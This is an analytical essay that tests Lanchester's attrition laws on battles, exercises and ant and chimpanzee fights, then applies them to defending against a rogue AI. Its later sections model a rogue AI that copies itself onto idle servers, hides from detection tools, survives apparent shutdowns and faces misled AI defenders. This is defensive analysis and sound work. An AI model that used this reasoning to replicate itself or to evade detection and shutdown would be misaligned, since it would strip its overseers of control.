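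On Iwo Jima, the Americans lost about 10,700 men in the first ten days and about 900 in the last ten. American strength stayed between 51,000 and 66,000 throughout, so it cannot explain such a steep fall, while the number of Japanese dropped to almost nothing. American losses therefore probably depended on how many Japanese were left to fight. But compounding also requires a side's losses to depend less on its own numbers than on the enemy's. The battle can't tell us much about this, because American strength varied so little and nobody recorded daily Japanese losses. Deitchman's guerrilla model and the square law use the same equation for American losses and differ only in how the Japanese lose men.

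Deitchman's model also seems closer to the conditions on the island. The Japanese fought from caves and bunkers, where the Americans often could not see them. The Americans could not all fight at once either. Stymfal notes that some spent the first four days taking a mountain in the south, which did not slow the advance in the north because the front there had no room for them.

Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, repeats another criticism of Engel, that he tested the model on the same data he had used to set its kill rates. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, found that the model also closely fitted a revised version of the data. A close fit is limited evidence for the model, since so many wrong models also fit.

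The simulated tank battles of Das and colleagues have the same weakness. The attacker lost 8.06 units on average in the simulation and 7.23 in their Lanchester model. For the defender, the figures were 3.13 and 3.09. But they had estimated the model's kill rates from that same simulation, and they did not compare the square law with the linear law.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two later databases each record both sides' daily strengths and losses in a large battle. One covers the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg that began in December 1944. The other covers about two weeks of the Battle of Kursk, fought between German and Soviet armies in July 1943.

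Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, combined each side's men, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and guns into one weighted measure of strength. He fitted four versions of the model to ten days of the campaign, and the linear law fitted best in all four. Other analysts reached different answers from the same database. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used every day of the campaign and added air sorties. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted, and that the logarithmic law was closest to his results. Dean Hartley found a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. Hung, Yang and Deng, in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, got the square law to fit better than Bracken's model by adding factors for tactics and timing.

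Lucas and Turkes (2004) explain in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* why one campaign could seem to support so many laws. Very different combinations of exponents fit the data about equally well, so a small change in method can greatly change which exponents fit best. None of the basic laws fitted either battle well or consistently fitted better than the others. With weighted strengths, R² was around 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, whichever law they used.

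They conclude that it doesn't matter which law an analyst uses, because with the right kill rates each gives about the same result. That is true for losses that have already happened, but the choice matters to a planner who wants to know what would happen if one side had twice as many men, because the laws then predict different results.

The laws fit poorly in these studies partly because the studies counted every combat unit in the campaign. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, counted only the units that were fighting each day, and the fit improved considerably. R² was 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. Dinges also used a computer to search for the best weights for tanks, guns and carriers, but these hardly improved the fit, and his best result came from giving a tank the same weight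 as a man.

Lucas and Dinges later divided Kursk into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, holding off counterattacks or withdrawing. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that all three laws then reached an R² of about 0.8, but so did a model that left out force sizes and predicted the average loss for each phase. Once a model accounted for what the armies were doing on a given day, their numbers added almost nothing to the fit.

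Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the 1950 Inchon-Seoul campaign in Korea and found that no single pair of kill rates fit. Treating the campaign as three battles of about a week each worked better, but they had data only on American casualties.

Pincombe and his co-authors also ran their own test on Kursk. They found that the Soviets lost more men for each German loss on days when they had a larger numerical advantage, with a correlation of 0.70 between the ratio of losses and the ratio of forces. The square law predicts that they would have lost fewer. Soviet losses seemed to rise with the number of Soviet soldiers and to depend little on the number of Germans.

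The ammunition records suggest one reason. Pincombe and colleagues multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day by the number of Soviet soldiers facing them, and found a correlation of 0.89 between the result and Soviet losses. The equations for unaimed fire predict this relationship when German strength is measured by ammunition used. The prediction fails when strength is measured by the number of soldiers, because on most days the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many of them were in the battle. Every Lanchester model assumes that twice as many soldiers produce twice as much fire, an assumption that apparently did not hold at Kursk.

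### Comparing many battles

The second method needs only each side's starting strength and total losses. The analyst plots the ratio of the two sides' losses against the ratio of their numbers, both on logarithmic scales, and fits a straight line to the points. If losses are small compared with the forces, the line's slope is p − q in the general equations, and adding 1 gives the strength exponent.

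The square law gives a slope of 1, the linear law 0 and the logarithmic law −1. If both sides fight equally well, a slope of −1 means that a side with twice its enemy's numbers loses twice as many men.

Daniel Willard tried this in 1962 on land battles fought between 1618 and 1905. He expected a slope between 0 and 1, because a large battle should contain some fights of each kind. He got slopes from −0.27 to −0.87, depending on how he grouped the battles. He remarked that the result should disconcert military theorists, since it seemed to mean that troops became better at killing as their own numbers fell.

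Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, suspected that large battles were the problem, because the armies in them are not fighting all the time. She chose 60 engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days. British forces attacked in 19, Americans in 28 and Germans in 13. Her slope was −0.59, in line with Willard's. The fit was also very poor, with the force ratio accounting for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the loss ratio.

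Johnson used training exercises instead of real battles. At the US Army's National Training Center in the California desert, visiting battalions fight a resident force that plays the enemy. The weapons fire lasers, sensors on the vehicles register hits, and relay stations across the training area record who hit whom. These conditions are close to those the square law assumes, because the ground is fairly open and a crew can usually tell when its target is out of action. In 157 of these mock battles from 1987 and 1988, Johnson found a slope of −0.91, with an R² of 0.48.

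| Data | Slope | Strength exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square law in theory | 1 | 2 |
| Linear law in theory | 0 | 1 |
| Willard's battles, 1618–1905 | about −0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Helmbold's 92 historical battles | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| Fain's 60 engagements | −0.59 | 0.41 |
| Johnson's 157 exercises | −0.91 | 0.09 |

(Fain's article assigns a slope of 0 to the square law and 1 to the linear law, but her equation implies the reverse, which is how Johnson has it.)

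Taken at face value, these exponents mean that superior numbers help less than even the linear law predicts, and in Johnson's exercises they hardly help at all. Johnson attributes this to suppression, which is fire that makes the enemy keep his head down even when it does not hit him. But suppression should make numbers count for more than they do under the square law, because a larger force can suppress more of its opponents, who then shoot back less.

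Of his other explanations, terrain is the most convincing. Dry stream beds cut through the desert floor, and a tank in one of them can fire at a few opponents while the rest cannot see it, so the larger force cannot use all its guns at once. He also mentions "killer tanks", single crews that score most of a battalion's hits. But if one crew in ten is that good, a force of twice the size has twice as many of them, and the exponent stays the same. Finally, he cites the military writer S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only a quarter of infantrymen ever fire their weapons. Historians have disputed this figure, and it would lower the kill rate without changing the exponent, unless the share of men who don't fire grew with the size of the force.

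### Why the ratio of forces predicts so little

The negative slopes could also arise if every battle follows the square law exactly. Suppose commanders fight only when the two sides are about equal in strength, so that the smaller force always has enough advantage in ground or skill to make up for its numbers. In an even fight, both sides shrink by the same percentage. A force twice as large therefore loses twice as many men, and the plotted line has a slope of −1.

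If 500 men on a ridge are an even match for 1,000 in the valley below, they lose 50 men for every 100 they kill. An analyst who collected many such battles would conclude that fighting follows the logarithmic law and that extra men give no advantage, although the force in the valley would have lost badly without its extra 500. The analyst would reach the same conclusion if every battle followed the linear law, because evenly matched sides lose equal percentages of their men under any of these laws.

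Real commanders are less careful than this, but they try to avoid hopeless battles. If they succeed only some of the time, the slope will fall between its true value and −1, which is where Willard, Helmbold and Fain all found it. At the training centre, the army set the odds to match what it expected in a European war. If it gave the attackers more vehicles because the defenders had better positions, that choice would have produced the same pattern.

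L. R. Speight had made the related suggestion that commanders at Kursk sent the forces they thought each mission needed. Pincombe and colleagues doubt this, arguing that such planning could create false support for the logarithmic law only if losses actually followed a mixture of the square and linear laws. But if commanders send more men where they expect the heaviest fighting, their losses will be higher where they have more men, whichever law applies.

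Fain's data weakly support this explanation. The analysts who compiled her 60 engagements had scored each side's fighting power, adjusting for terrain, weather, posture and sometimes training and morale. When Fain replaced the ratio of men with the ratio of these scores, the slope rose from −0.59 to 0.47, which would make the strength exponent about 1.5. The fit was still poor, and the analysts presumably knew who had won when they made their adjustments. Fain also admitted that the scores stretch the meaning of a kill rate. Still, we should expect the slope to change sign if small forces tend to fight where they have other advantages.

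Posture alone can make up for a large difference in numbers. Fain found that defenders in fortified positions had nearly three times the attackers' kill rate. Under the square law, that would let about 580 defenders match 1,000 attackers. She also tried both laws on each side's losses separately. In attacks on fortified positions, the attackers' losses seemed to follow the square law and the defenders' losses the linear law, as in Deitchman's model. In attacks on weaker positions, the pattern was reversed, and in delaying actions, the square law seemed better for both sides. She called these findings very tentative because she had few engagements of each kind and chose between the laws partly by judgement.

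Skill varies as well. In one of Fain's plots, seven attacks caused unusually heavy losses relative to the number of attackers, and five of those attacks were German. Seven cases are too few to prove anything about German troops, but they show how differently two forces of the same size can perform.

So the ratio of forces is a poor guide to who wins, as both Willard and Fain concluded. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles databases of historical battles, plotted the ratio of forces against the ratio of losses for 628 cases and found mostly noise. It also found no clear difference between battles from 1600 to 1900 and those from 1904 to 1991, and counts this against Lanchester's idea that modern weapons had changed the value of numbers. This second point is weaker, since soldiers already had firearms throughout the earlier period. Numbers are still of some use as a guide, because the larger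 army won most of the battles on Osipov's list.

Large battles raise a further difficulty because they consist of many small ones. Suppose that 1,000 Blue soldiers face 500 Red soldiers, and they fight five against five in 100 separate places while the other 500 Blue soldiers wait in the rear. All of them aim their fire, so each small fight follows the square law. But each fight is even, so both sides lose all the men they sent, and Blue has 500 survivors, the same result as under the linear law.

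Two older studies found signs of this. According to Johnson, Herbert Weiss's 1966 study of the American Civil War found that in small battles a large advantage in numbers went with relatively low losses, as the square law predicts, but that in battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides the larger army tended to lose more men. Osipov had noticed something similar half a century earlier. He kept the square law for small battles but proposed an exponent of 3/2 for large ones, because an army's losses seemed to grow with the square root of its own size.

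### Are battles a fair test?

Defenders of the laws reply that Lanchester described a single engagement under stated conditions and that a campaign lasting weeks meets none of those conditions. Bracken himself wrote that the square law should hold to the extent that both sides concentrate their forces. He expected the linear law to hold where a campaign breaks up into small engagements in which the larger side usually has no local advantage.

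Some evidence supports this reply. Dinges got a much better fit by leaving out units that were not fighting. Fain cites a 1970 study of Korean War battles that made simulated units follow the real units' tactics. Its model predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 per cent, but the method forced the model to match the record at the beginning and end of each battle, so this accuracy is less impressive than it looks.

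Fain picked short engagements because they should have suited the equations better, but they fit no better than Willard's long list of battles. Johnson's exercises were shorter still and came closer to Lanchester's conditions than most real battles do, yet their slope was the furthest from the square law. Defenders of the law can fairly answer that neither study separated the effect of numbers from the effects of terrain and skill. But by that standard, almost no historical battle could refute the law, and none could confirm it.

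The Dupuy Institute, which supplied much of the data for Kursk, considers that the equations failed. Hartley and Helmbold called the square law neither proven nor disproved. These verdicts can both be right. The laws have failed to predict losses from the number of men in an army, but historical battles are poor evidence of whether the laws describe fights in which a known number of fighters can all reach each other.

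### Staged fights between animals

Biologists have put twice as many ants into the same space to fight while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with soldiers and live ammunition. According to *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, fights between groups of animals range from a series of duels, much like those of Lanchester's swordsmen, to several attackers ganging up on one victim, much as his riflemen do.

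Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams staged battles between groups of fire ants at different numerical ratios and counted the dead (*An empirical test of Lanchester's square law*, 2005). This was the first quantitative test of the law on nonhuman animals. The results did not fit the square law. A group's strength grew roughly in proportion to its numbers, and the ratio of the two sides' deaths depended only weakly on the sides' numbers. In the terms used for human battles, the slope was close to 0 and the strength exponent was close to 1.

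This is better evidence than any of the battles provide because the experimenters chose the odds, so a small group of ants could not wait to fight until it had better ground. The result also suggests that numerical superiority does not always compound when several fighters can attack the same enemy. Fire ants bite and sting, so each has to reach its opponent and hold on to it. An extra ant adds to its side's killing only if it can find and reach an enemy, and many probably could not. The result might have been different if the ants could attack from farther away.

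Chimpanzees seem to behave as though an advantage in numbers compounds. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Michael Wilson, Nicholas Britton and Nigel Franks, 2002) used experiments in which researchers played the call of a single unfamiliar male to wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Groups with three or more adult males usually called back loudly and approached together. Smaller groups tended to stay silent and were less likely to approach. A model based on the square law predicted this willingness to fight. It also predicted that when there are several males on each side, chimpanzees should join a fight only if they outnumber their opponents by at least 1.5 to one, a ratio that makes them 2.25 times as strong under the square law.

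The study measured decisions, not deaths, so it cannot show that chimpanzee fights follow the square law. Any animal that prefers good odds would behave roughly this way. But the square law is plausible here, because several males can hold down a lone victim while others attack him, leaving him little chance to hurt any of them.

The most direct test of the conditions varied the terrain. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Samuel Lymbery and colleagues (2023) first used the computer game *Age of Empires II* to set strong soldiers against larger numbers of weaker ones, on open maps and on maps with obstacles. Every soldier of a given type in the game has the same abilities, so only terrain and numbers changed. Superior numbers were a greater advantage on open maps than on maps with obstacles, where individual strength mattered more.

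Lymbery and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two kinds of ant: the large, strong Australian meat ant and the Argentine ant, an invasive species in Australia that is much weaker but lives in huge colonies. The researchers kept the number of meat ants constant and increased the number of Argentine ants from one set of battles to the next, using both simple arenas and complex ones that broke up the space. Fewer meat ants died in the complex arenas.

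Lanchester's two laws suggest why. Suppose that ten meat ants face 40 Argentine ants and that each meat ant is eight times as effective. In the open, if every ant can join in, the Argentine ants would win because they have twice the meat ants' strength (40² is 1,600, and 8 × 10² is 800). In passages so narrow that the ants can meet only one at a time, the meat ants would win because they have twice the Argentine ants' strength (8 × 10 is 80, against 40).

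The experiment supports the direction of this effect but not these particular figures. Lower mortality among the meat ants is not enough to determine the strength exponent, because obstacles can also reduce the number of encounters, which would lower deaths even if numbers mattered as much as before. The game result is limited because programmers decided how soldiers move and how closely they can crowd round an enemy. But the ant and game results are consistent, and neither depends on commanders choosing their battles. If the same holds outside the laboratory, clearing undergrowth would help the Argentine ants without increasing their numbers.

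## What would count as a unit, a shot and a loss in cyber conflict

An ant killed in a fight is lost permanently, but a computer program that defenders stop may be running on another machine a minute later. Anyone who applies Lanchester's equations to cyber conflict therefore has to decide what each side can lose. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) notes that the equations describe how two abstract quantities rise and fall, and that other researchers have already applied them to attack and defence on computer networks. But there is no accepted theory of which quantities to use. In *Toward a Multi-Echelon Cyber Warfare Theory*, Yang and Zhu (2025) write that most research deals with particular incidents or techniques and that nobody has a unified theory of how to conduct cyber operations.

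### Units and losses

A rogue AI has at least five things that defenders could count and try to take away:

| Unit | How defenders remove one | What the rogue AI needs to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running instance | Stop the process | A copy of the model and a free machine |
| Compromised machine | Cut off access or rebuild the machine | Another machine it can break into |
| Account | Revoke the password or access token | Another stolen or newly created account |
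| Unused software flaw | Patch the software | Another flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Computing power | Seize the hardware or switch it off | Money, or more hijacked machines |

Suppose a rogue AI runs 100 instances on 100 hijacked servers and keeps copies of its model on 50 idle servers. Defenders find and stop 50 of the instances. If each instance counts as a unit, the rogue AI has lost half its force, which under the square law would leave it with a quarter of its strength. But it can start 50 new instances on the idle servers and be back at 100 the same day. If the defenders also took back the 50 servers that the stopped instances ran on, the rogue AI has lost a third of its machines and, after starting the replacements, has no spares. It then loses an instance with each further server it loses.

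MacKay could count either individual soldiers or sections of ten because the ratio between them is fixed. The ratio of instances to servers is not fixed, since a rogue AI can lose many instances without losing any servers. The sensible unit is whatever the AI cannot replace during the conflict.

Police operations against cybercriminals show that counting the wrong unit can mislead. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* describes the seizure of 330 web domains from a criminal phishing service in March 2026. Activity fell to a quarter of its earlier level for two days and then recovered completely, at least among the customers of CrowdStrike, a security company. The domains were closer to ammunition than to soldiers. Some had escaped the seizure, the service's operators apparently acquired new internet addresses within days, and nobody had announced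 any arrests.

The Record's *Three 'cybercrime as a service' operations undercut by Microsoft, law enforcement* reports another operation that took down 326 servers and 142 domains and recovered about 27 million stolen login credentials. These totals differ enormously, and none of them shows what share of their strength the criminals lost, the figure needed for an attrition model.

Unused software flaws could serve as a unit, since attackers find them one at a time and a patch can destroy one for good, but attackers depend on them less than this suggests. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, points out that AI agents can overwhelm defences just by using known methods faster. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that only 32 per cent of the break-ins that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with the exploitation of a flaw. On average, attackers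 were exploiting flaws about a week before a patch came out, so a patch often removes a flaw that attackers have already used.

Instances are the obvious unit if we think of AI as labour, as in the Information Age headline *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026). Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations could achieve, and that AI agents will relieve it. If he is right, skilled labour will no longer be scarce, and the main limit will be whatever the agents need in order to run.

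That makes computing power the best candidate in a long conflict. It is also a better measure than the number of machines, because instances vary in size. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran tests on deliberately vulnerable servers with one model that fits on a single graphics processor and another that needs two. Each successful copy ran without further help from the original, so stopping the original would not have stopped the copies.

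The authorities have to find a rogue AI's computing power before they can take it away. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing the AI's internet addresses to the hardware behind them. In the optimistic case, the AI has reached only a few data centres, which the authorities can easily locate and shut off, but tracing could also be effectively impossible. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it very likely that even a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster of computers.

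### What a shot would be

A defender's closest equivalent to a shot is an attempt to find and remove a rogue instance. The defender examines a machine or an alert, decides whether something is wrong, and if so stops a process, closes an account or disconnects a server. The kill rate is the number of rogue instances that one defending instance removes per day.

AI could speed up the examination more easily than the removal. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* says that human defenders often need permission to stop a process, remove a user or take a service offline, because a mistake can interrupt the organisation's business. It predicts that organisations will also be reluctant to let AI systems take these steps without permission. If one manager has to approve every removal, a thousand defending instances may remove rogue instances no faster than ten would.

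Damage assessment is also hard, because a defender can usually see that a process has stopped but not whether the same model is running somewhere else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible "shadow population" of AI agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that keep acting without oversight. Ordinary intruders already cause a similar problem. Kutscher describes a backdoor, a hidden means of access, that routinely survives both reboots and the standard clean-up.

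An attacker's shot is an attempt to break in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* says that an attacker loses little from a failed attack unless it reveals the attacker's methods or infrastructure. If it does, defenders can share what they have learned, and the method may no longer work against anyone. Unlike a rifleman's miss, which uses up one bullet, a failed cyberattack may therefore make the weapon itself useless.

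A larger difference is that Lanchester's riflemen shoot at each other, while most intruders are after data, money or control of a machine.

### CNA's model of cyber combat

In *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, Spey and Rogozinski (2024) built a simulation that allows for both kinds of target. They work at CNA, an American research organisation, and the US Navy funded the study. Each side has one or more teams of intruders, a stock of weapons, and tools that guard its own network. A weapon may be malicious software, a technique or a stolen account, and a tool may be a firewall, an antivirus program or a routine for reviewing logs.

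Time passes in equal steps. Breaking into the enemy's network and moving towards the target each take a team a random length of time. At every step a team spends inside the network, each of the enemy's tools has a chance of detecting it. Defenders can watch a detected team to limit the damage, or they can neutralise its weapon. If they neutralise the weapon, every team using it has to leave and start again with a different one.

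A team that reaches its target can destroy one of the enemy's tools or weapons, or collect points from a valuable location. The points stand for benefits outside the cyber conflict, such as stolen intelligence or a disabled water plant. Both sides also acquire new tools and weapons over time. The simulation ends when one side has 1,000 points or time runs out, and Spey and Rogozinski repeat it hundreds or thousands of times to see how much the results vary.

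In this model, a team that is detected loses its weapon and the time it has invested, but it is never eliminated. The two sides can therefore wear down only each other's weapons and tools.

The chance that every tool misses an intruder in one step is the product of each tool's chance of missing:

(1 − p₁/w) × (1 − p₂/w) × … × (1 − pₙ/w)

Here p₁ is the first tool's basic chance of detecting an intruder, n is the number of tools, and w is a number that rises as the intruder's weapon becomes harder to detect. If every tool has the same basic chance p, the formula shortens to (1 − p/w)ⁿ. With ten tools and p/w equal to 1 per cent, an intruder has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a step undetected.

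In the model, skilled intruders can pause to reduce their risk, but an unskilled intruder's attempt has the same chance of ending at every step it reaches. More unskilled intrusions should therefore end in the first step than in any later one. Spey and Rogozinski compared this prediction with a public database in which 1,301 incidents had a recorded duration of at least a day. They fitted separate curves to the durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years. The fits were good, with R² between 0.79 and 0.95.

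They call this a partial validation, but it is rather weak. The curve for days implies that defenders catch about a quarter of the remaining intruders each day, which would leave only one in 5,600 after a month. The database, however, contains more than three times as many intrusions recorded in months as in days, and no single detection rate can produce both groups. This does not refute the model, which allows intruders to differ in skill, but the evidence then shows little more than that shorter intrusions outnumber longer ones within each group. The database also contains only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed and voluntarily reported.

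Spey and Rogozinski next work out how good an intruder must be to stay hidden for two years on average, if every tool checks once each workday. With 220 workdays in a year, the intruder must survive an average of 440 days of checks, so its chance of escaping detection each day must be 0.99773. If the network has five tools, each can have only about one chance in 2,200 of detecting the intruder on a given day. With 100 tools, that falls to one in 44,000.

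They conclude that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better than the defender. The arithmetic is right, but "better" is a strange word for the result. If the tools checked eight times a day instead of once, the chance of detection per check would have to be about eight times smaller for the intruder to stay the same two years, even though neither side's skill had changed.

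More recent figures suggest that the chance of detection varies widely. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between break-in and detection in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. If the chance of detection were constant from day to day, these medians would correspond to daily chances of about 4.8 and 0.6 per cent.

### What another detector adds

Spey and Rogozinski find that each additional tool of equal quality brings a smaller relative benefit. A second tool nearly doubles the protection from the first, but an eleventh helps no more than improving each of the first ten by 10 per cent. They therefore suggest that defenders of a well-equipped network should usually improve their tools, or train the users better, before buying more.

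Applied to the two-year intruder, their formula gives:

| Tools | Average workdays before detection | Workdays saved by one more tool | Chance of staying hidden for 10 workdays | Chance of staying hidden for 440 workdays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 440 | 73 | 98% | 37% |
| 10 | 220 | 20 | 96% | 14% |
| 20 | 110 | 5 | 91% | 2% |
| 40 | 55 | 1 | 83% | 0.03% |

The third column shows diminishing returns, as expected when numbers count in direct proportion. Each doubling of the tools halves the average time to detection, so adding one more tool saves less time when there are already many.

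In the last two columns, however, doubling the tools barely affects an intruder that needs ten days but greatly reduces the chance that one needing two years stays hidden, because it has to escape twice as many checks over the whole period. More defenders can therefore help much more than proportionally against a rogue AI that has to stay hidden for a long time. This is not compounding in Lanchester's sense, because the benefit comes from making one intruder escape many checks and would be the same if that intruder were the only one.

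Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, finds an even stronger effect when an attacker must get through layers of defence one after another. If each layer fails with probability p, an attack gets through n layers with probability pⁿ. Suppose each layer stops only 57 per cent of attacks. Ten layers then keep the chance of any breach to one in 1,000 against about five independent attacks, and 20 layers keep it at that level against about 21,000.

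Lohn also considers attackers that learn and so don't have to break the same layer twice. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the attacker, who then has to leave. The chance that at least one attacker gets through all 15 layers is less than 5 per cent. By his formula, doubling the number of attackers would raise that chance to about 9 per cent, but doubling the number of layers would reduce it to about two in 100 million.

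If defenders could turn extra AI instances into extra layers, their numbers would matter far more than even the square law predicts. It is doubtful that they could, because both Lohn and the CNA model multiply probabilities as though each defence failed independently of the others. Spey and Rogozinski include in each tool's chance of detection the possibility that it cannot detect a particular weapon at all, but a tool that misses an intruder for that reason today will probably miss it again tomorrow.

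Suppose that half of all intruders hide where no tool can see them, and that the tools have a 2 per cent chance each day of catching each of the others. After 300 days, slightly more than half of all intruders will still be hidden. Averaging the two groups into a 1 per cent daily chance for everyone would give an estimate of only 5 per cent. Kutscher's backdoor is a real example. It runs on network devices that cannot run the usual security software, and it has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

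The same problem could affect defenders that are all copies of one AI model. A thousand copies can examine a hundred times as many machines as ten copies can. But if the model does not recognise a certain trick, a thousand copies examining the same machine are about as likely to miss it as one copy. Layers also protect only the targets behind them, so they would not help to find a rogue AI running on its own hardware.

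### Attrition on one side only

The second CNA finding is that intruders should collect points and leave the enemy's tools and unused weapons alone. Spey and Rogozinski admit that this is "partly an artifact of the model design". In the model, a side wins by collecting points and never loses them, so any other action helps it win indirectly at best.

An intruder skilled enough to survive has little need to destroy one of the defender's tools, because removing one of many barely changes the intruder's chance of being detected. Destroying an unused weapon helps only if the enemy is about to run out, because a side with two teams and three weapons can do as well as one with two teams and 50.

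The first of these reasons depends on the number of tools. By the same formula, an intruder that removes one of five tools lasts about 25 per cent longer on average, which may be worth the trouble. With 40 tools, the gain is less than 3 per cent.

If intruders ignore the defenders, only the intruders suffer attrition. Defenders remove rogue instances, while the rogue instances steal data or computing power and leave the number of defenders at B₀. As with the hunters and the deer, removing a rogue instance protects its next victim but doesn't save any defenders.

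The harm rogue instances do before they are gone depends on what limits how fast defenders can remove them. If defenders spend nearly all their time searching, each has a small, fixed chance c per day of finding any given rogue instance. With B₀ defenders, the average instance then survives for 1/(cB₀) days, and R₀ instances together operate for R₀/(cB₀) instance-days. This total doubles if there are twice as many rogue instances or half as many defenders.

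If the rogue instances are easy to find but each takes a fixed time to remove, the defenders clear them at a steady rate bB₀. The rogue AI then gets a total of R₀²/(2bB₀) instance-days. Ten defenders who each remove one instance a day need ten days to clear 100 instances, and the total is 500 instance-days. Twenty defenders cut that to 250. With ten defenders and only 50 rogue instances at the start, the total is 125.

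So the rogue AI's numbers can count squared in the harm it does, because a larger group both does more damage per day and takes longer to clear. The defenders' numbers count only once in either case. (These calculations leave out any new copies that the rogue AI makes during the hunt.)

### When intruders attack the defenders

Real intruders sometimes attack defences. Many organisations run endpoint detection and response software, which watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* reports that attackers now routinely disable this software before they encrypt a victim's files, and that the security company ESET has tracked nearly 90 tools for doing so. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), analysts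 at Cisco Talos judged that one such tool could disable more than 300 products.

In the CNA model, a team's effort to destroy tools is mostly wasted because it has to find and destroy them one at a time. A method that blinds most of a network's detectors at once is clearly worth using, but it affects only one victim and need last only until the encryption is finished. AI instances that analyse the victim's data from another site keep running and can still defend everyone else. In Lanchester's terms, the attacker has reduced the instances' kill rate in one place without reducing their number.

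Attackers could do more lasting damage by targeting the systems the defenders run on. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups, the services that control user accounts, and the software that manages virtual machines. Through that software, they can disable every virtual machine on a system at once. An organisation that ran its defending AI instances on such a system would lose them too, possibly along with the accounts they needed to work.

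Even with such losses, numerical superiority might not compound. Once a single intruder controls the management software, it can switch off ten defending instances or a thousand, and a second intruder adds nothing. The defenders' losses depend only on how many of them share the system, as under the logarithmic law, so superior numbers give them no advantage. Splitting the defenders across separate systems would protect them better than adding more to the same one.

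Attackers can also try to mislead an AI defender instead of shutting it down. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that hostile text in security logs could sometimes mislead AI analysts, and that defences reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A misled instance is still running, so it is not a loss in the usual sense, but it may ignore an intruder or, if it has the authority, shut down something harmless. Identical copies are likely to fall for the same deception, so having more of them would not necessarily make the defence safer.

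The defenders' numbers would compound only if rogue instances removed defenders gradually, and did so faster when there were more rogue instances. This could happen if rogue instances had to break into the defenders' systems one by one while the defenders were hunting them. A rogue AI that mainly wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to avoid such a fight, since every attack on a defender risks detection.

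## Opponents that replace their losses by copying themselves

A rogue AI that avoids fighting the defenders can use the time to copy itself. Lanchester's basic equations include no reinforcements, and the American landings that Engel added for Iwo Jima came from outside the battle, at times that did not depend on how the fighting was going.

### Reinforcements during a battle

Suppose both sides use aimed fire and Red receives v new soldiers per unit of time:

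dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = v − bB

Blue needs v/b soldiers just to remove the newcomers as fast as they arrive. Only the Blue soldiers above that number reduce Red's force, and if B stands for them alone, the equations turn back into the ordinary ones. The parity condition is therefore

b(B₀ − v/b)² = rR₀²

With 1,000 Blue soldiers, 500 Red soldiers and Osipov's kill rate of 0.04 on both sides, the results are:

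| Red reinforcements per unit of time | Blue soldiers needed to offset them | Blue survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 866 |
| 5 | 125 | 843 |
| 10 | 250 | 809 |
| 15 | 375 | 750 |
| 20 | 500 | Even fight |

Red wins if it receives more than 20 reinforcements per unit of time, even though it starts with half of Blue's numbers. But soldiers are less effective when they arrive gradually than when they fight from the start. At ten per unit of time, about 200 reinforcements arrive before Red is destroyed, and Blue loses 57 more men than it would have without them. If the same 200 had been there from the start, Blue would have lost 152 more.

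Reinforcements add more strength to a large force than to a small one, because under the square law strength depends on the square of the whole force's size. Reinforcements equal to a tenth of Blue's force raise its strength by 21 per cent, since 1.1² is 1.21, so repairing the damage from a cyberattack that has lowered Blue's kill rate is the better choice only if it raises that rate by more than 21 per cent. Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, puts the threshold at 1 per cent because he squares only the reinforcements' own number.

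### Malware that spreads through an army

Computer worms and viruses do copy themselves, and military analysts have combined them with Lanchester's equations. Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, joined the aimed-fire model to a standard model of epidemics. Blue's force consists of S vulnerable units, I infected ones and P patched ones, which the malware can no longer infect. Infected units keep fighting, but at a lower kill rate, b′. In the form that Yildiz sets out, the equations are:

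dR/dt = −b(S + P) − b′I

dS/dt = −ξSI − ηSP − rR · S/B

dI/dt = ξSI − ηIP − rR · I/B

dP/dt = ηSP + ηIP − rR · P/B

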